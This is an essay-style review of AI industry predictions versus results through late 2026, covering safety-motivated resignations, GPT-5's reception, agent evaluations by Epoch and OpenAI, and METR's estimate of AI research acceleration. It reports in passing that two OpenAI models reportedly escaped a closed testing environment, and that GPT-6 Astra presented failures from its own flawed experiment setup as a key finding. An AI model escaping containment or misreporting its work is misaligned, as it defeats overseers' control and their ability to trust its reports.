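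Coxon gave up money to do this, because Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before they own any of their shares and he left after four, as he told Axios in *Scoop* (2026). He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could profit if talk of doom raises the value of every lab. But he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which someone trying to promote its stock would be unlikely to do.

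Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, said that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Coxon also said that executives use milder words with the press than in private. If he is right, the companies' leaders are understating their beliefs in public, not exaggerating them for marketing.

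In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation. He also remembered hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer may have been sincere.

Coxon was not the first to leave. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least five safety-motivated departures or mass statements from the leading labs since 2023. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, compared with more than 100 million for Coxon's. Lichtenberg thought much of the difference was due to Americans turning against data centers in the meantime. He also warned that beliefs can spread through repetition whether or not they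 are true, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Leike.

The resignations are strong evidence that some people in the industry believe the warnings, as is the agreement of scientists such as Bengio, who had no lab's shares to promote. They are much weaker evidence about companies' motives. A lab can pay hundreds of frightened people to do real safety research and still, without lying, choose to publicize their fears when that helps it raise money or win over officials.

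Coxon's own complaint was about the companies, and it resembles Herrman's. The Next Web noted that he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, not fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He thought colleagues were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pressing ahead.

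A company's equivalent of resigning would be to give up revenue or a lead over its rivals. Anthropic does this on a small scale with its filters against biological weapons, which account for a few percent of the cost of running some models. Lichtenberg recounted that in July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. In September, Axios described the companies as practically begging for regulation or a global pause while going "full speed ahead".

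## What was predicted and what was released

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and had not released a successor eighteen months later. Herrman ended his 2024 Intelligencer column by writing that the growing gap between big models was creating a "speculative void" among AI's most devoted followers, and that the void was filling with "paranoia, fear, and a little bit of fraud".

The labs were still releasing models. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which was faster and could hold a spoken conversation, and Anthropic followed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. But people who remembered how far GPT-4 had surpassed GPT-3 were waiting for another improvement that large, and neither model delivered it. Herrman's description was accurate when he wrote it but was out of date before the magazine's next issue.

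In that column he also described harms from products people could already use. He noted that fraudsters were cloning the voices of people's relatives. He worried about vulnerable users too, and thought it would be difficult to come up with a more obvious trigger for latent mental illness than machines that pretend to be human, made by people who "talk in riddles about the apocalypse". That concern did not depend on AGI ever arriving, and it has held up well. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which was more than half a million of its 800 million weekly users. Some of them would have had these symptoms anyway, so the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill.

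### From Strawberry to GPT-5

The rumor behind the strawberry hoax was true. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the "reasoning" model it had code-named Strawberry. Earlier chatbots began answering at once, but OpenAI trained o1 to write out a long series of intermediate steps first, in which it could correct mistakes and try different approaches. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. It also said that GPT-4o would remain more capable for many common uses in the near term.

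So o1 was a large advance, but not the singularity. Herrman had summed up the pitch to investors as "Much bigger models are coming", but much of o1's improvement came from using more computation on each answer. When OpenAI did release a much bigger model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, Altman called it "giant" and "expensive" and warned that it wouldn't crush benchmarks. Taken literally, OpenAI's talk in September 2024 pointed to the wrong method, but someone who ignored all of it would have missed probably the most important technical change of the period.

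OpenAI, then worth $300 billion, released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (Goldman, 2025). The night before, Altman had posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*. *GPT-5 failed the hype test* (Field, 2025) reports that he had also compared the model to the first iPhone with a high-resolution screen and said he never wanted to go back. Newser's *Our ChatGPT Overlords Have an Update* quotes him as saying at the launch that using it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything".

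Many reviewers were unimpressed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told reporters that GPT-5 showed "modest but significant improvements" on the latest benchmarks. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport found it slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. OpenAI had called GPT-5 a significant step toward AGI, and a reviewer quoted in *GPT 5*, an encyclopedia article, replied that if so, "it's a very small step". The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* called Altman's reasons for the claim remarkably unspectacular.

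Others liked the model. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information praised its coding, and Matteo Wong of The Atlantic found it fast and intuitive. Wong thought that once every major chatbot was useful, what mattered was how it felt to use. Herrman also considered GPT-5 from the point of view of casual ChatGPT users. That is a fair way to judge a product whose maker has promised everyone an expert on demand, but it doesn't test the limits of the model well, because most people never ask a chatbot a question that only the newest one can answer.

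Defenders of GPT-5 replied that reviewers were comparing it with the wrong model. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a forum post that collected early reactions, describes the mood at launch as mostly disappointment but calls the model an "enormous step up from GPT-4". Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, show how both could be true. GPT-4 answered about 39% correctly, OpenAI's o1 about 77%, its successor o3 about 83%, and GPT-5 about 86%. GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's score, but people who had already been using o3 gained about three points.

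*Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) describes companies releasing minor upgrades more and more often to stay ahead of one another, and mentions that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in the same week as GPT-5. A lab that held back two years of improvements for one big launch would have been losing customers for most of that time.

The newsletter Understanding AI argued that disappointment was inevitable after the leaps from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that OpenAI had done nothing in particular to hype the new version. The first point is persuasive, but the second is hard to reconcile with Altman's Death Star post. His "PhD-level" claim had some basis, since experts with doctorates score around 70% on GPQA questions in their own fields, but an exam in three sciences is weak evidence of expertise "in anything". Several people also drew conclusions from the launch that held up poorly. Some pushed back their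 estimates of when AGI would come, and a few discussed whether the basic method of training models had reached its limits. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, described the reaction as the reverse of the panic over the Chinese model DeepSeek r1 that January, when people had overrated an ordinary good model. He thought they were now underrating one.

### The swing of early 2026

In February 2026, Herrman opened *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* by describing "yet another swing in popular narratives about AI". Late in 2025, he wrote, notable insiders doubted the direction of research, and even chief executives with money at stake were openly discussing a financial bubble. Then updates to several major models made them much better at writing software. Much of the new enthusiasm was for Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and Herrman noted that the company had long ago bet on making money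 by automating the tech industry.

Programmers noticed the same change. Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about AI tools, wrote on January 4 that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models felt like an inflection point. He thought they were only incrementally better but had crossed an invisible line that opened up many much harder coding problems. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a job takes twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 12% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 67%. Users can therefore experience a small gain in reliability as a sudden jump in usefulness.

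Willison dated the change in the software to November, when people were still talking about a bubble. The mood changed some weeks later, so Herrman was right to treat it as a separate subject. But the word "swing" suggests a change that reverses, and the improvement in coding did not reverse, though Herrman never predicted that it would.

The companies' own messages were also inconsistent. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, announced a "new class of intelligence", while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called recent progress surprisingly slow and promised big leaps. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* added that a growing number of researchers considered language models a dead end.

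Pachocki's promise came true in September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. According to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, the model scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath. When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of its problems. Brockman said that AGI had arrived. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, was more careful about Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5.2. He defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which leaves out physical work and most of what a job involves. He judged that Fable was "almost" there, though it still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks.

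### Real work in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, gave six leading models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results as it would mark an employee's (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. In October the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

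Some of the failures were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the tested models so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but drew a chart too cluttered to read. Both models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgment.

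Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

These results support doubts that high benchmark scores mean a machine can do someone's job, but not the claim that progress has stalled. Hong and colleagues recalled that when Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job in an earlier experiment, the AI failed every task. By October, Epoch had dropped a basic charting task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and that work is now partly automated. If evaluators remove tasks once models master them, the results will tend to show models failing every task even as they improve.

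OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, gave more favorable results for the coding agents that its researchers use every day. The company estimated that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models.

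OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so part of the rise from 23% to 46% could come from better choices rather than better agents. Interviewees complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. That is the opinion of people whose employer sells the agents, though they would also have to work in the smaller team.

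Epoch and OpenAI can both be right. An agent that finishes 46% of its assignments is very useful to a researcher who can check the results and discard the failures, but it would do an employee's job very badly. Whether the promise of automated research has come true depends on whether OpenAI was promising a tool for researchers or a replacement for an employee.

### The mathematics results

Mathematical claims are easier to judge, because a proof is right or wrong whatever its author stands to gain. In 2026, OpenAI announced progress on problems in fields such as geometry and cryptography that mathematicians and computer scientists had long failed to solve. On October 6 it also released a collection of results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs that a computer can check. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised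 fourteen others, The Rundown AI reported.

Altman's forecast that novel insights would come in 2026 was right, because a new proof of a long-open problem is a novel insight in any ordinary sense. The proofs also meet one of the checkable parts of Amodei's description of powerful AI. They don't establish either man's larger claims about medicine, poverty or democracy.

### The gap between public and internal models

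The evidence that most resembles the labs' grandest predictions is also the hardest for outsiders to check. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its team spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. They tentatively attributed some 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

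Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. AP (2026) told general readers that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, a broader claim than a finding about tasks with clear answers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went much further. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report. She calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That result depends mostly on the compounding, which requires each doubling of speed to make the next one easier, or at least no harder. METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic redacted the analysis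 of bottlenecks.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. There is still some reason to trust the evaluators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not confirming what they already believed. METR's tests of public models alone also give some support, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) drew on those tests.

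The "speculative void" Herrman described between releases no longer exists. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was among Epoch's leading models in late October, and Fable 5.2 was out within weeks. His remark about secrecy still holds, but the labs now hide more important things than launch dates. Mowshowitz observed that public models alone could support the argument that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thought the scores of unreleased models ruled this out, and outsiders saw those scores only because Anthropic gave METR access and allowed it to publish them. He praised the company for that, and also backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the rest.
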